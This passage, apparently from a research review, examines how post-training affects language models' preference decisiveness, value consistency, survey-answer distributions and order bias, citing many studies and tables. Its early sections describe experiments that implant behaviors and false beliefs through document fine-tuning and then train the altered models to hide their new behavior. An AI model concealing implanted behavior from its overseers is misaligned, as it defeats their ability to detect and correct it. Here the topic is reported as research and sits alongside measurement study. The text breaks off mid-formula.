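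Preference cycles followed the same pattern in Qwen. Nutter and colleagues took sets of three items with neighboring scores and calculated the chance that independent choices among them would form a cycle. That chance would be 25% if each choice were a coin flip. It was 11.6% in the untouched model, 18.0% after direct training and 13.5% after grafting. Some of these increases may reflect the fall in decisiveness.

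### Decisiveness by post-training stage

The Olmo 3 checkpoints allow a finer comparison. After base training, the 32-billion-parameter version splits into an Instruct branch, which answers directly, and a Think branch, which reasons before answering. Nutter and colleagues trained the last checkpoint before the split on the animal-welfare documents, and separately trained the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of each branch on them. They then added each resulting weight change to every checkpoint of its branch.

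The unmodified final Instruct model scored 61.3. Applying the weight changes learned at the SFT, DPO or final stage lowered its score to between 31.9 and 44.2, while applying the change learned before post-training gave 63.4. The final Think model scored 33.2 unmodified, 18.0 to 21.6 with the later changes, and 35.3 with the earlier one. Results on the SFT and DPO checkpoints were similar. The earlier change left decisiveness the same or raised it by up to 2.9 points, while the later changes lowered it by 14 to 27 points.

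The boundary therefore lies between the base model and SFT. A weight change learned on the SFT checkpoint, before DPO and reinforcement learning, still does serious damage, so these later stages do not cause the vulnerability. The result also counts against the idea that a weight change does more harm when it is applied further from the checkpoint where it was learned, since the change learned on the base model is applied furthest away and does the least harm.

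The two branches also differ by 28 points before any documents are added, although they share a size and a base model. This suggests the choice of post-training has a large effect on measured decisiveness, but the chat format may account for some of the difference. In a separate test of beliefs, the untouched Think model gave real people and things only a 77% chance of being real, against 94% for the Instruct model. The researchers suspect that Olmo's use of thinking tokens disturbs such measurements. The preference test also uses next-token probabilities, so it could have the same problem.

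Qwen3-14B provides a stronger comparison. For another experiment, Nutter and colleagues briefly trained Qwen3-14B-Base on more educational web text, then tuned it on 200,000 examples of chat, science and software engineering. Its decisiveness was 17.6, compared with 65.3 for the official chat model that Qwen's developers built from the same base. The two models' pretraining and size were almost identical, so nearly all of the 48-point difference must come from post-training or from how well each model handles the questions. The lightly tuned model still answered 74.9% of MMLU questions correctly, but it scored only 45.3% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, compared with about 84% for the official chat model.

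The 17.6 does not show what post-training added, because light tuning could have raised a low score or lowered a high one. The most direct evidence would be the decisiveness of the unmodified base model. Other figures are easy to mistake for this one because "base" sometimes refers to a post-trained model. In several of Nutter and colleagues' tables, the "base" column contains scores for the untouched chat model, and Tan and colleagues use "base model" for a post-trained model before they alter it.

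### Whether the damage shows where preferences came from

Nutter and colleagues hypothesize that document training interferes with "the post-training that gave the model its coherence", but damage from training doesn't show where an ability came from. In the lightly tuned Qwen model, training directly on the documents cut MMLU accuracy from 74.9% to 54.3% and accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, from 82% to 3%. Models learn most of their general knowledge in pretraining, and base models can solve many GSM8K problems, so post-training did not create everything that the documents damaged. Grafting preserved more of both abilities, with scores of 63.7% on MMLU and 65% on GSM8K. An ability that holds up better under grafting therefore did not necessarily come from post-training.

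The results for Llama-3.3-70B support the hypothesis better because the damage was more selective, affecting the chat model's preferences more than its knowledge. Direct training and grafting both lowered its average score on capability tests from about 79 to 73, but direct training lowered decisiveness by 43 points and grafting by only 12. Wang and colleagues found stronger preferences in more capable models, but a general loss of capability can't explain the large difference between the two methods here.

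Evidence is mixed for a rival reading, that any further fine-tuning damages preferences, whatever their origin. The variety of training methods in Tan and colleagues' collections supports it, but a later stage of Nutter and colleagues' experiment supports it only in part. In that stage, they used supervised fine-tuning on conversations to make the altered models hide their new behavior. The grafted Llama's decisiveness fell from 73.3 to 44.8. Decisiveness rose from 41.6 to 52.6 in the Llama that had learned directly from the documents, and from 33.4 to 45.9 in its Qwen counterpart. The effect of further fine-tuning therefore depends on the data and on the state of the model beforehand.

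Grafting might also preserve preferences simply because it changes the model less. The grafted Llama showed only about a third of the increase in the intended behavior that direct training produced. The final Olmo Instruct model treated the documents' fictional company and AI system as real in 90% of free-form answers after direct training and in none after grafting, so it is less impressive that the graft did no harm there. DeepSeek is a counterexample, since its graft produced slightly more of the behavior than direct training did and still reduced decisiveness less. Nutter and colleagues ran a better-controlled test by training five false claims into Qwen3-14B, such as Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They stopped direct training early, when the model believed the claims about as strongly as the grafted one did. Decisiveness was 33.1 after direct training and 60.1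 after grafting, so differences in how well the models had absorbed the claims cannot explain most of the gap.

Nutter and colleagues chose grafting on the intuition that documents suit a base model, which has only trained on plain text. By the many-speakers argument, this might also protect preferences, because a chat model trained on documents may learn their content but also drift back toward writing as whoever might have written them. A base model already writes that way, so its weight change would contain mostly the content. Some of the altered models do seem to slip out of the assistant's role. Tan and colleagues found references to the fictional AI or its maker in 15.2% of 18,584 completions from Qwen models trained on such documents, and in a sample of 300 of these, 41% had nothing to do with the prompt. A developer of the models commented that the team had trained the Qwen versions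 without reasoning and with a new chat template, which probably explains their broken reasoning and may also have affected their preferences.

Even if training on documents does move a model away from the assistant character, the assistant's preferences could have come from either pretraining or post-training. Post-training might have taught them, or it might have made the default a character from the pretraining data that already had most of them. Under both explanations, preferences would be expected to become less stable when the model stops writing as that character. The explanations differ on what a base model would choose if a prompt alone made it write as the same assistant.

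## The view that tuning makes value answers less even

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) put about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics to base and chat models. On average, a base model's answers agreed with each other more than a chat model's did, the opposite of what we would expect if post-training gave a model a single character. Base models were also about equally consistent on every topic, whereas chat models were very consistent on some topics and very inconsistent on others.

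One possible explanation is that tuning settles some questions but not others. The tuning data might consistently favor one side on women's rights but contain mixed answers about euthanasia. A base model that averages over many writers would have only weak opinions on both. On this view, tuning creates firm opinions, but those on different questions can contradict each other.

### How the study scored inconsistency

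Moore and colleagues had GPT-4 write the topics, the questions and about five wordings of each question. Some topics were controversial, such as gun control, and some were not, such as Thanksgiving. GPT-4 also labeled each possible answer as supporting or opposing the topic. The total of 8,005 counts every wording and translation separately, so there are far fewer distinct questions. The English set has about 130 on 28 controversial American topics. Two of the researchers checked the English versions by hand and removed topics, such as education reform, whose questions had little in common.

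The researchers compared base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 at 70 billion parameters and Yi at 34 billion, so size was fixed within each pair. They randomized the order of the options and read the probabilities of the option letters. They confirmed that the letters received most of the probability, so strong-looking preferences did not rest on tiny numbers. The base models needed a worked example, "Is this a question?", with the answer "yes". The chat models apparently did without it, so the prompts differed, and the example may have made the base models more likely to answer "yes".

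Each answer consists of two probabilities, one for supporting the topic and one for opposing it. To compare two answers P and Q, the study uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M),

where M is the average of P and Q, and each sum runs over the two stances. The divergence is 0 when the answers are identical and grows as they separate. For a group of answers, the researchers find the centroid, which is the distribution with the lowest average divergence from all of them, and average each answer's distance from it. A model that gives the same probabilities every time scores 0. One that is certain of support in half its answers and certain of opposition in the other half scores 0.46, the maximum.

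Scores for inconsistency within a topic, on American topics in English, were as follows.

| | Mean | Most consistent topic | Least consistent topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B base | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B chat | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Human participants | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |

The chat model was about 60% more inconsistent than its base model on average, and its scores covered almost the whole scale. In that respect it was closer to the human participants, 84 of whom each answered several questions about one topic, while 81 others answered different wordings of the same question. The large models were at least as consistent as people on both tests. But people could answer only yes or no, while the measure for models also captured slight changes in probability. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that this probably exaggerates human inconsistency, and the gap narrowed when they used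 entropy instead.

Chat models were usually somewhat less consistent in free text than in multiple choice, although Llama 2 was more consistent in free text. Most models also became slightly more consistent, relative to the maximum possible score, when they could decline to take a side. Some of the inconsistency may therefore come from forcing a model to choose.

### Steady on women's rights, unsteady on euthanasia

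Llama 3's chat model was less consistent than its base model on euthanasia but more consistent on women's rights, which the averages don't show. Inconsistency rose from about 0.2 in the base model to 0.4 in the chat model on euthanasia, and fell from about 0.1 to 0 on women's rights.

Some of this comes from the questions. All four on women's rights, such as whether women should receive equal pay for equal work, invite the same answer. Three of the five on euthanasia ask whether it is morally acceptable, whether it should be legal, and whether people have a right to decide when they die. The other two ask whether legalization could be misused or lead down a slippery slope. Someone who wants legal euthanasia with strict safeguards could reasonably say yes to all five, and the study would record three answers in support and two in opposition. If all five answers are certain, that split scores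 about 0.44, close to the chat model's score.

A high score on this topic can therefore come from a mixed but coherent view. Moore and colleagues expect less agreement within a topic than between paraphrases, since a person might oppose euthanasia morally but not legally. They also warned in the first version of the paper that questions on some topics may be less alike than questions on others, which could explain the high scores of both models and people.

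A model that answers "yes" to every question would produce the same pattern. It would score 0 on women's rights, where every "yes" supports the topic, and 0.44 on euthanasia. It would also look more consistent on uncontroversial topics, because "yes" means support in 94% of the uncontroversial American questions and only 65% of the controversial ones. Llama 3's chat version was more than twice as consistent within uncontroversial topics as within controversial ones, but for GPT-4o the difference was only about 17%.

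Moore and colleagues found that models lean toward "yes". When they kept only the questions where "yes" means support, overall consistency changed little, so this lean can't explain the main result. Sex education was also among the most consistent topics, even though consistent support for it requires answering "no" to some questions, such as whether abstinence-only teaching is best. However, the check using only "yes"-means-support questions covered overall scores, so a tendency to answer "yes" could still account for much of the contrast between euthanasia and women's rights.

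Paraphrases provide a cleaner test, because two wordings of a question should get the same answer whatever the model's view. The paper contradicts itself about Llama 3 on this test. According to the text, the chat model is "about 33% less paraphrase consistent" than its base model, but according to the relevant figure's caption, Llama 3 is the only exception to base models being more consistent.

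The caption is probably right. In the first version, Moore and colleagues wrote "consistent" in all three of this passage's comparisons, apparently where they meant "inconsistent". They corrected two of them in the revision and seem to have missed the third. The sentence also contrasts Llama 3 with "all other chat models", which makes sense only if Llama 3 differs from them. With that correction, Llama 3's chat version is about a third less inconsistent across paraphrases than its base, while the chat versions of Llama 2 and Yi are more inconsistent than theirs.

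With tuning, Llama 3, the newest of the three families, thus became more consistent when a question was reworded but less consistent when the question itself changed. Fierro and colleagues also found the first result in most of their instruction-tuned LLaMA models on facts and language tasks. The second result could reflect mixed views, a habit of saying yes or real contradictions, which are hard to tell apart here.

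### Weak reversals and firm agreement

The score also depends on how decisive a model is. Suppose a base model gives 55% support on one question and 45% on a related one. It has reversed its answer, but the divergence between the two is only 0.007 bits. A chat model that moves from 95% support to 70% favors the same side both times, yet its divergence is 0.085 bits, about twelve times as large.

These figures in bits are on a different scale from the study's scores. The study's maximum of 0.46 matches the square root of the divergence, calculated with natural logarithms, between an answer given with complete certainty and an even split. Its maximum of 0.56 for questions with a third, neutral option fits the same rule. The table converts some invented pairs of answers to the study's scale.

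| Probability of support | Same side both times? | Divergence between the answers, in bits | Score on the study's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55%, then 45% | No | 0.007 | 0.035 |
| 67%, then 33% | No | 0.085 | 0.12 |
| 95%, then 70% | Yes | 0.085 | 0.12 |
| 100%, then 0% | No | 1 | 0.46 |

Llama 3 base averaged 0.12, the score a model would get if its answers kept switching between two-to-one in favor and two-to-one against. Even its worst topic score, 0.20, could come from answers switching between 77% and 23% in favor. The base model's low scores could therefore reflect weak leanings that often change direction.

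Tuning tends to sharpen probabilities, which alone could produce the uneven pattern. If a model's log-odds all become five times larger, answers of 70% and 80% turn into 98.6% and 99.9%, and their score falls slightly, from 0.04 to 0.03. Answers of 55% and 45% turn into 73% and 27%, and their score rises from 0.035 to 0.17. After tuning, the model would look steadier on topics where the base model already leaned one way and much less steady on topics where it was divided, even though no leaning had changed direction.

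This is only a possible explanation, since the published averages don't show how close the base models were to an even split. Moore and colleagues also had a good reason to use probabilities. Counting final answers would treat a model that is evenly split between support and opposition every time the same as one that switches from certain support to certain opposition, and the second is surely more inconsistent.

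The data and code are public, so a reanalysis could test the explanation in two ways. The simpler is to count how often the more probable answer changes within a topic or a set of paraphrases. If Llama 3 base reverses as often as the chat model, its better score reflects weaker leanings. Small random shifts would inflate this count for a model near 50%, so it should be used alongside the original score. The other is to shrink the chat model's log-odds until that model is as decisive as its base model, then recalculate every topic's score. If euthanasia still scored far above women's rights, with a wider gap than in the base model, tuning must have changed the leanings themselves.

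### A Qwen pair under framing and pressure

A newer paper, *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (September 2026), includes a test of whether tuning makes a model treat different values more unequally. It takes ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including power, security and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), and sets them against each other in 36 scenarios. In one scenario, a country plans a project that would give it control of a region's water but ruin the ecosystems downstream. GPT-4o writes out the scenarios and scores the responses. The main study covers ten chat models, and an exploratory appendix runs the same tests on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B.

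When the prompt assigned a role, both the base and tuned versions expressed each of the ten values most strongly when playing someone who supports it and least strongly when playing someone who opposes it. This flexibility therefore did not require tuning.

In the framing test, the model reads that critics believe prioritizing a value can cause harm, then analyzes their criticism. GPT-4o rates the response's attitude to the value from −2 (rejection) to +2 (strong defense). The base model averaged −0.67 on power and +0.15 on universalism. The tuned model averaged −1.35 and +0.58, so the gap between the two values grew from 0.82 to 1.93. This resembles the wider spread between topics that Moore and colleagues found in chat models, but it isn't evidence of contradiction, because a model can coherently defend universalism and criticize power.

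In the pressure test, the model receives an urgent message that any delay will be disastrous and that it must make a binding choice between two values. The researchers measured how much each value's priority changed from the ordinary version of the scenario.

| Value | Change in the base model | Change in the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Power | +2.97 | +0.77 |
| Stimulation | +0.39 | −0.49 |
| Hedonism | +0.30 | −0.96 |
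| Conformity | −1.34 | +0.40 |
| Universalism | −1.87 | +0.07 |

These differences are large for scores from a six-point scale, and three of the five values moved much less in the tuned model. The base model's shifts may come from the order of the options rather than from pressure increasing its preference for power. The pressure prompt presents the two values as Option A and Option B. In the study's list of conflicts, power, stimulation and hedonism always come first in their pairs, while conformity and universalism always come second. If the prompt keeps that order, a base model that merely favored Option A would raise the first three values and lower the last two, which is what happened. The tuned model's changes don't divide this way, so tuning may have reduced an order bias. Running each conflict in both orders would show whether it did.

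The researchers warn against generalizing from this one family, and results from other families support their caution. Because base models do poorly on rating scales, *Value Entanglement* (2026) compared the activations of matched base and tuned models, measuring how strongly each model's representation of moral goodness correlates with its representation of economic value. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation differed between the two versions by 0.05, which was not statistically significant. The difference was 0.58 in Gemma-2 9B and 1.31 in Mistral-Small 24B, where the correlation must have changed sign because the difference is greater than 1. Results from Qwen alone would have suggested that tuning has little effect on this measure.

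### Model size, newer models and tuning data

Moore and colleagues did not test whether their result holds across model sizes, because smaller models had trouble answering in the right format. They did include Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with their base versions, but most of the smaller models showed an order bias. The researchers suggest that larger models may avoid some of the inconsistency that earlier studies found in small ones. Their results can't show whether tuning widens the differences between topics more in a large model than in a small one.

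The three families are also old now, and current chat models seem consistent when only the wording changes. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten moral scenarios, each worded two ways. Every model gave the same verdict on both wordings of at least nine scenarios, with or without reasoning first, although with only ten pairs the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. The study counted verdicts, not probabilities, so sharpening could not have inflated the inconsistency. Changing the demographic details of the people in a scenario led to more inconsistency. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave conflicting verdicts in three of ten sets and GPT-5.5 in two. With reasoning, each did so in one. The study tested no base models, so it can't show whether tuning caused either the consistency or the conflicts.

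A steady verdict may not survive an argument either. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) tests separately whether a verdict stays the same when the order of presentation is reversed and whether it holds when a user supplies premises. Reinforcement learning on moral arguments, with the models rewarding their own arguments, made them decisive but easily swayed. A chat model could therefore answer paraphrased questions consistently and still change its verdict when a user argues with it.

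The cause of this unevenness is uncertain. Moore and colleagues suspected the fine-tuning data but could not examine it because the models' developers had not released it. *Value Drifts* (2025) points to supervised fine-tuning as the stage to investigate. It found that this stage brings a model's stances close to those in the instruction data, and that later preference training on widely used datasets changes them very little, since the preferred and rejected answers express similar values. Preference training could override the earlier stances when the two answers were chosen to differ widely in values. The study measured which side models took, not how consistently they took it. But if the instruction data supports one side on women's rights and both sides on euthanasia, a tuned model could learn to answer consistently on the first topic and inconsistently on the second.

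Moore and colleagues recommended studying this question with fully open models, which now include the Olmo 3 family. Asking its checkpoints the same questions would show at which training stage the differences between topics appear, and whether they are larger in the bigger model.

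## Whether a base model's survey answers express opinions

The base models that Moore and colleagues tested were about equally consistent on every topic, which could mean that their answers had little to do with the topics. A base model might respond mostly to the option letters, or spread its probability evenly across the options because nothing in the prompt shows who is answering. In either case, there would be no earlier opinion for tuning to change. Researchers can check for this by comparing a model's answers to opinion polls with those of thousands of people.

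### Comparing models with American groups

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, introduced the method that became standard. They gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research's polls of Americans. For each question, they left out refusals and compared the probabilities the model gave the option letters with how the whole sample and 60 demographic groups had answered.

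Most of the options form a scale, such as "a great deal" down to "not at all". The researchers therefore used the Wasserstein distance W, which measures how much probability has to move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other. With N options, the match on a question is

1 − W/(N − 1),

which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for two that sit entirely at opposite ends of the scale.

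This score favors models that spread their probability across the options. Suppose 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of people choose the four options on a scale. A model that assigns 25% to each option scores 0.83, while a model that assigns 100% to the most popular answer scores 0.67.

The table shows how well two OpenAI models matched people of different political views. Davinci is a base model, and text-davinci-003 was trained with RLHF.

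| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

Davinci's answers were closest to those of moderates, while those of text-davinci-003, the tuned model, were closest to those of liberals. But text-davinci-003 matched every group less closely than davinci did, including liberals, because it typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. For example, its approval of Joe Biden was above 99%. When the researchers adjusted each group's answers to give more weight to the most common one, text-davinci-003 resembled liberals and moderates much more closely. The companies had not fully described their models, so the study's base and tuned models may not be matched pairs.

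The base models were all closest to people who were moderate, had low incomes and were Protestant or Catholic. Santurkar and colleagues suggested that the models had learned from similar pools of writers on the internet. OpenAI's ada, a far smaller base model than davinci, matched moderates even better, with a score of 0.822. If the score measured knowledge of public opinion, the smaller model would probably have scored lower.

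### What remains after shuffling the options

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) proposed a simpler explanation, based on the order of the options, in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. Suppose a survey asks whether a city should build a tram, and a model gives option A a probability of 70% whether A means "yes" or "no". When "yes" is option A, this looks like 70% support, but the average probability of "yes" over both orders is 50%, so the apparent opinion was only order bias.

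The researchers asked 43 models, with 110 million to 175 billion parameters, 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey. People's answers are spread out on some questions and concentrated on others. They divide almost evenly on sex, but most people answer "no" when asked if they have given birth in the past year. With the options in their original order, a base model's answers were about equally spread out on every question, and larger models' answers were more spread out. Every model favored the letter A. This bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and tuning did little to reduce it.

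After the researchers averaged over the possible answer orders, base models of every size gave close to an even split on every question. The tuned models' answers varied more between questions, so they depended more on what was asked. But tuning usually didn't bring the answers closer to the census, except in the largest models, above about 70 billion parameters. Even GPT-4, the closest, was nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

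This explains Santurkar and colleagues' results for base models without reference to the models' training data. In Pew's polls, the answers of moderates, people with low incomes, Protestants and Catholics are closest to an even split. The answers of widowed people and those over 65, whom all the models matched poorly, are furthest from one. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that order bias could also explain the tuned models' apparent shift toward liberals. But Santurkar and colleagues had already repeated their analysis with the options in other orders and considered their results robust.

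Averaging can also hide a real preference when the order bias is strong. Suppose a model would choose "yes" 70% of the time without letter bias, but is so biased toward A that it chooses A 99.2% of the time when A means "yes" and 95.9% of the time when A means "no". It then chooses "yes" 99.2% of the time in one order and 4.1% in the other, an average of about 52%. If the bias adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities recovers the 70%. The even split found in small base models could therefore hide weak opinions. The split is more convincing evidence that large base models have no opinion, because their answers were already fairly even before averaging.

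Order bias may be less of a problem in newer models, though the evidence conflicts. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, asked 43 models to vote on bills, decide court cases and answer election surveys. Shuffling the options made little difference except in Llama 3.2 1B, by far the smallest model. The researchers recorded only each model's top choice, so a fall in that choice's probability from 90% to 60% would not have counted as a change.

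Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, found much larger effects in four families of tuned models. They measured the share of prompt versions that gave a model's most common answer. This share was 0.485 for factual questions and 0.328 for questions about opinions and values when they reordered the options, and 0.938 and 0.888 when they paraphrased the instructions. The figures for reordering are surprisingly low, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the software compared the letters or the text of the chosen options in opinion questions. If it compared letters, a model that always chose the same opinion would look inconsistent.

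### Interviewing a base model

In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) used free-text answers, which involve no option letters, to test three matched pairs of base and chat models on 59 of Pew's questions about economics. For the base models, they wrote each question as part of an interview and let the model continue as the participant. They told the chat models to answer as a survey participant. The researchers sampled 100 answers per question and used another language model to assign each answer to one of Pew's four options. They also asked every model for the percentage of people who would choose each option.

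The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from people's answers, so lower is better. An even split would score 0.582.

| Matched pair | Base, sampled | Tuned, sampled | Base, stated | Tuned, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

All three base models beat the even split when they answered in their own words, so their answers depended on the question. This advantage nearly disappeared on a measure that ignores how far apart the options are. They tended to put answers in the right part of the scale but often got the percentages wrong.

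The better evidence comes from interviews in which the participant first gave an identity, such as "I am a Democrat." The researchers compared the differences between six such groups in the models' answers with the differences between the same groups in real people's answers. The correlation was 0.61 to 0.75 for base models and 0.35 to 0.59 for tuned ones. The differences were about 70% as large as the real ones in base models and about twice as large in tuned models. A model that chose answers by their letter or split its answers evenly could not have reproduced these differences.

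This fits the earlier account of a base model as a mixture of speakers. The model has learned much about what different people think, and the interview elicits this better than a bare list of options. But the model gives a Democrat's answers after one prompt and a Republican's after another, so neither set expresses the model's own opinions.

The comparison with tuned models is less controlled, because the base and tuned models differed in their prompts as well as their weights. The judging model also couldn't classify 13% to 21% of the base models' answers. Format probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though. The researchers sampled the chat models at a high temperature to make their answers more varied, but those answers still shared 8 to 14 times as many two-word phrases with one another as the base models' answers did.

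### Average opinion, spread and steadiness

Tuning can change a model's average opinion, the spread of its answers and their consistency across wordings, and each can change without the others. Suppose a base model supports a policy in 40% of its answers to one wording of a question and 70% of its answers to another. If a tuned model supports it in 55% of answers to both, tuning has made the answers more consistent but left the average unchanged and the spread nearly the same. If support then rises to 95% for both wordings, the average rises and the spread narrows, but the answers are no more consistent across wordings.

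In the available studies, model size has its clearest effect on how closely a tuned model's distribution of answers matches people's, mainly when the model states percentages. Size has a weaker effect on tuned models' average opinion, and no consistent effect on how much their answers change when questions are reworded.

The average opinion usually moves left with tuning. In *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), base models scored close to zero on a measure of political bias, while their tuned versions were significantly further left. Model size made little difference among the open tuned models. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), however, found a trend with size, with larger tuned models mostly leaning toward the libertarian left. It describes this tendency among models that respond to the statements reliably, so small models may look neutral only because they handle the questionnaire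 badly.

A base model's score near zero is similarly ambiguous, because the model may have a lean that its answers don't show. The base models in *Only a Little to the Left* gave poorer answers, and their scores had large margins of error. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found about three left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, averaged across several training datasets. The ratio was about 2.5 to 1 in the Pile, a large pretraining collection, and about 6 to 1 in a set used for supervised fine-tuning. A base model that reproduced the political text in its training data would already lean left, and tuning might strengthen that lean or just make it visible on a questionnaire.

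Strong opinions can also cancel out in an average. Aldahoul and colleagues found that models with moderate overall scores often gave strongly liberal answers on some topics and strongly conservative ones on others, much as many voters do. In Santurkar and colleagues' study, even text-davinci-003 gave conservative answers on religion.

### Questions on which people agree or divide

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether tuning helps more on some questions than others. It combined 20 datasets of human answers, including polls, moral dilemmas and economic choices, and had 45 models predict how a described group would respond. A score of 100 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means a prediction no better than assuming an even split among the possible answers.

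In 13 pairs of base and tuned models, tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where most people agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement increased and disappeared at a normalized entropy of about 0.8, where 0 is unanimity and 1 is an even split. For a question with two options, that is a split of about 76 to 24. On the most divisive questions, tuning made the predictions worse.

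Hedging alone could produce this pattern. Suppose a base model always predicts a 50–50 split and its tuned version always predicts 80–20 in favor of the more popular answer. If people split 95–5, the base model is off by 45 points and the tuned model by 15. If people split 55–45, the base model is off by 5 and the tuned model by 25. The base model does better on the divisive question even though it predicts the same split for every question. Most real base models scored above zero, so their predictions do contain some information about how people answer, but the best scored only 15.9.

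The study also compared models of different sizes within each family, so it is one of the few sources on how size and instruction tuning interact. These are the scores for Qwen2.5.

| Parameters | Base | Tuned | Change with tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8.8 | −12.0 | −20.9 |
| 7 billion | 8.8 | 6.4 | −2.4 |
| 14 billion | 11.9 | 20.8 | +8.8 |
| 32 billion | 12.3 | 23.8 | +11.5 |
| 72 billion | 13.3 | 27.6 | +14.3 |

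From 7 to 72 billion parameters, the base model's score rose by 4.6 points and the tuned model's by 21.3, an interaction between size and tuning of 16.7 points. Tuning lowered the score in the 3-billion-parameter pair but raised it a lot in the largest pair, so a study of only one pair could have reached the opposite conclusion from a study of the other. OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 show the same reversal between their smallest and largest models.

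However, Hu and colleagues used letter probabilities for the base models and stated percentages for the tuned ones, because each method suits its kind of model. When they used letter probabilities for tuned models, every one they tried did worse, and many scored far below zero. The interaction may therefore show that larger tuned models are better at stating percentages. This is a skill in estimating other people's opinions, and it is weak evidence of how the model itself would answer. The title of *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) suggests that a tuned model can have the first ability without the second.

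Grief-Albert and colleagues' results support this reading. In the Olmo 3 pairs, the larger tuned model was much better at stating percentages than the smaller one, but its sampled answers were no closer to people's answers. Tuning increased the distance between the two by 0.158 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.200 in the 32-billion-parameter one. Two sizes are only weak evidence of a trend, but there is no sign that larger models recover the spread of answers lost in tuning.

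Order bias also explains some of the apparent loss of spread in the answers. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) found that Llama-2-7B-chat predicted survey answers worse than models without instruction tuning because it put a high probability on one letter, such as "A", regardless of how people answered.

The prediction task may also narrow answers. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) had models predict individuals' survey responses from limited information, and found that the predictions varied too little in both conventional supervised models and language models. Guesses about one person's answer based on a few facts tend toward the average. Removing the safety training from two chat models raised the variance of one model's answers from 0.85 to 0.90 of the human level and lowered the other's from 0.67 to 0.45.

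Post-training doesn't have to narrow the range of a model's answers. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) describes a form of post-training designed to preserve that range. The resulting models usually did as well as their base versions on tasks where a model must adjust its answers to match examples in the prompt, while ordinary instruction-tuned models struggled.

### Leading questions and typing errors

The wording of a survey question changes people's answers in predictable ways. People tend to agree with statements put to them, and they respond differently to "forbid" and "not allow". Typing errors hardly affect their answers. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested nine models for five such biases and for their reactions to three kinds of scrambled spelling. The models included base and chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.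 The researchers sampled 50 answers to each version of a question.

No model reproduced all five human biases, and every model reacted to misspellings. The 70-billion-parameter base model came closest to human behavior. The chat models generally changed their answers less than the base models when a question was leading, especially when it invited agreement or replaced "not allow" with "forbid". But they changed their answers more when words were misspelled. Misspellings significantly affected both versions of a model in 29 comparisons. The effect was larger in the chat model in 23 of the 29, and 81% larger on average.

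Whether tuning makes answers steadier depends on what changes in the question. Fierro and colleagues' instruction-tuned models were mostly steadier under paraphrase than their base model, while two of Moore and colleagues' three chat models were less steady than their base models. Tjuatja and colleagues found no consistent trend with size in either the base or the chat models, although a few biases grew or shrank steadily from the smallest base model to the largest.

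Current chat models give fairly steady answers when the wording stays the same. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) gave each of eight models the same survey ten times. Two runs of the same model chose different options 13% of the time on average, compared with 22% for runs of two different models. The rate for a single model ranged from 5% for Claude Opus 5 to 21% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Rewording a question is a harder test than repeating it. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) asked models about politicians' posts, putting the question in five ways for each post. They accepted a stance only if at least four of the answers agreed and none took the opposite side. They then compared the accepted stances with the model's free-text replies.

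Sharper probabilities magnify small shifts near an even split, which could explain why misspellings affected the Llama 2 chat models more. But unless the answers are already close to certain, sharper probabilities should also magnify the effect of leading questions, which generally affected the chat models less. Sharper probabilities alone are therefore unlikely to explain both results.

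## Whether tuning changes preferences or only sharpens probabilities

A chat model that picks the same outcome 95% of the time may have gained a preference during tuning, or tuning may have only made the base model's weak preference show up as a more extreme probability. Researchers can't easily tell which happened from preference questions, because nobody knows what the right probability would be. Factual questions have correct answers, so researchers can check whether answers a model gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and whether tuning changes this.

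Sharpening here means multiplying every log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), by the same factor. Raising a model's temperature to T does the reverse by dividing the log-odds by T, which moves probabilities toward an even split but never changes which of two options is more likely. If tuning only sharpens probabilities, a single temperature should undo its effect.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. For N answers, with B_m the set of answers in bin m,

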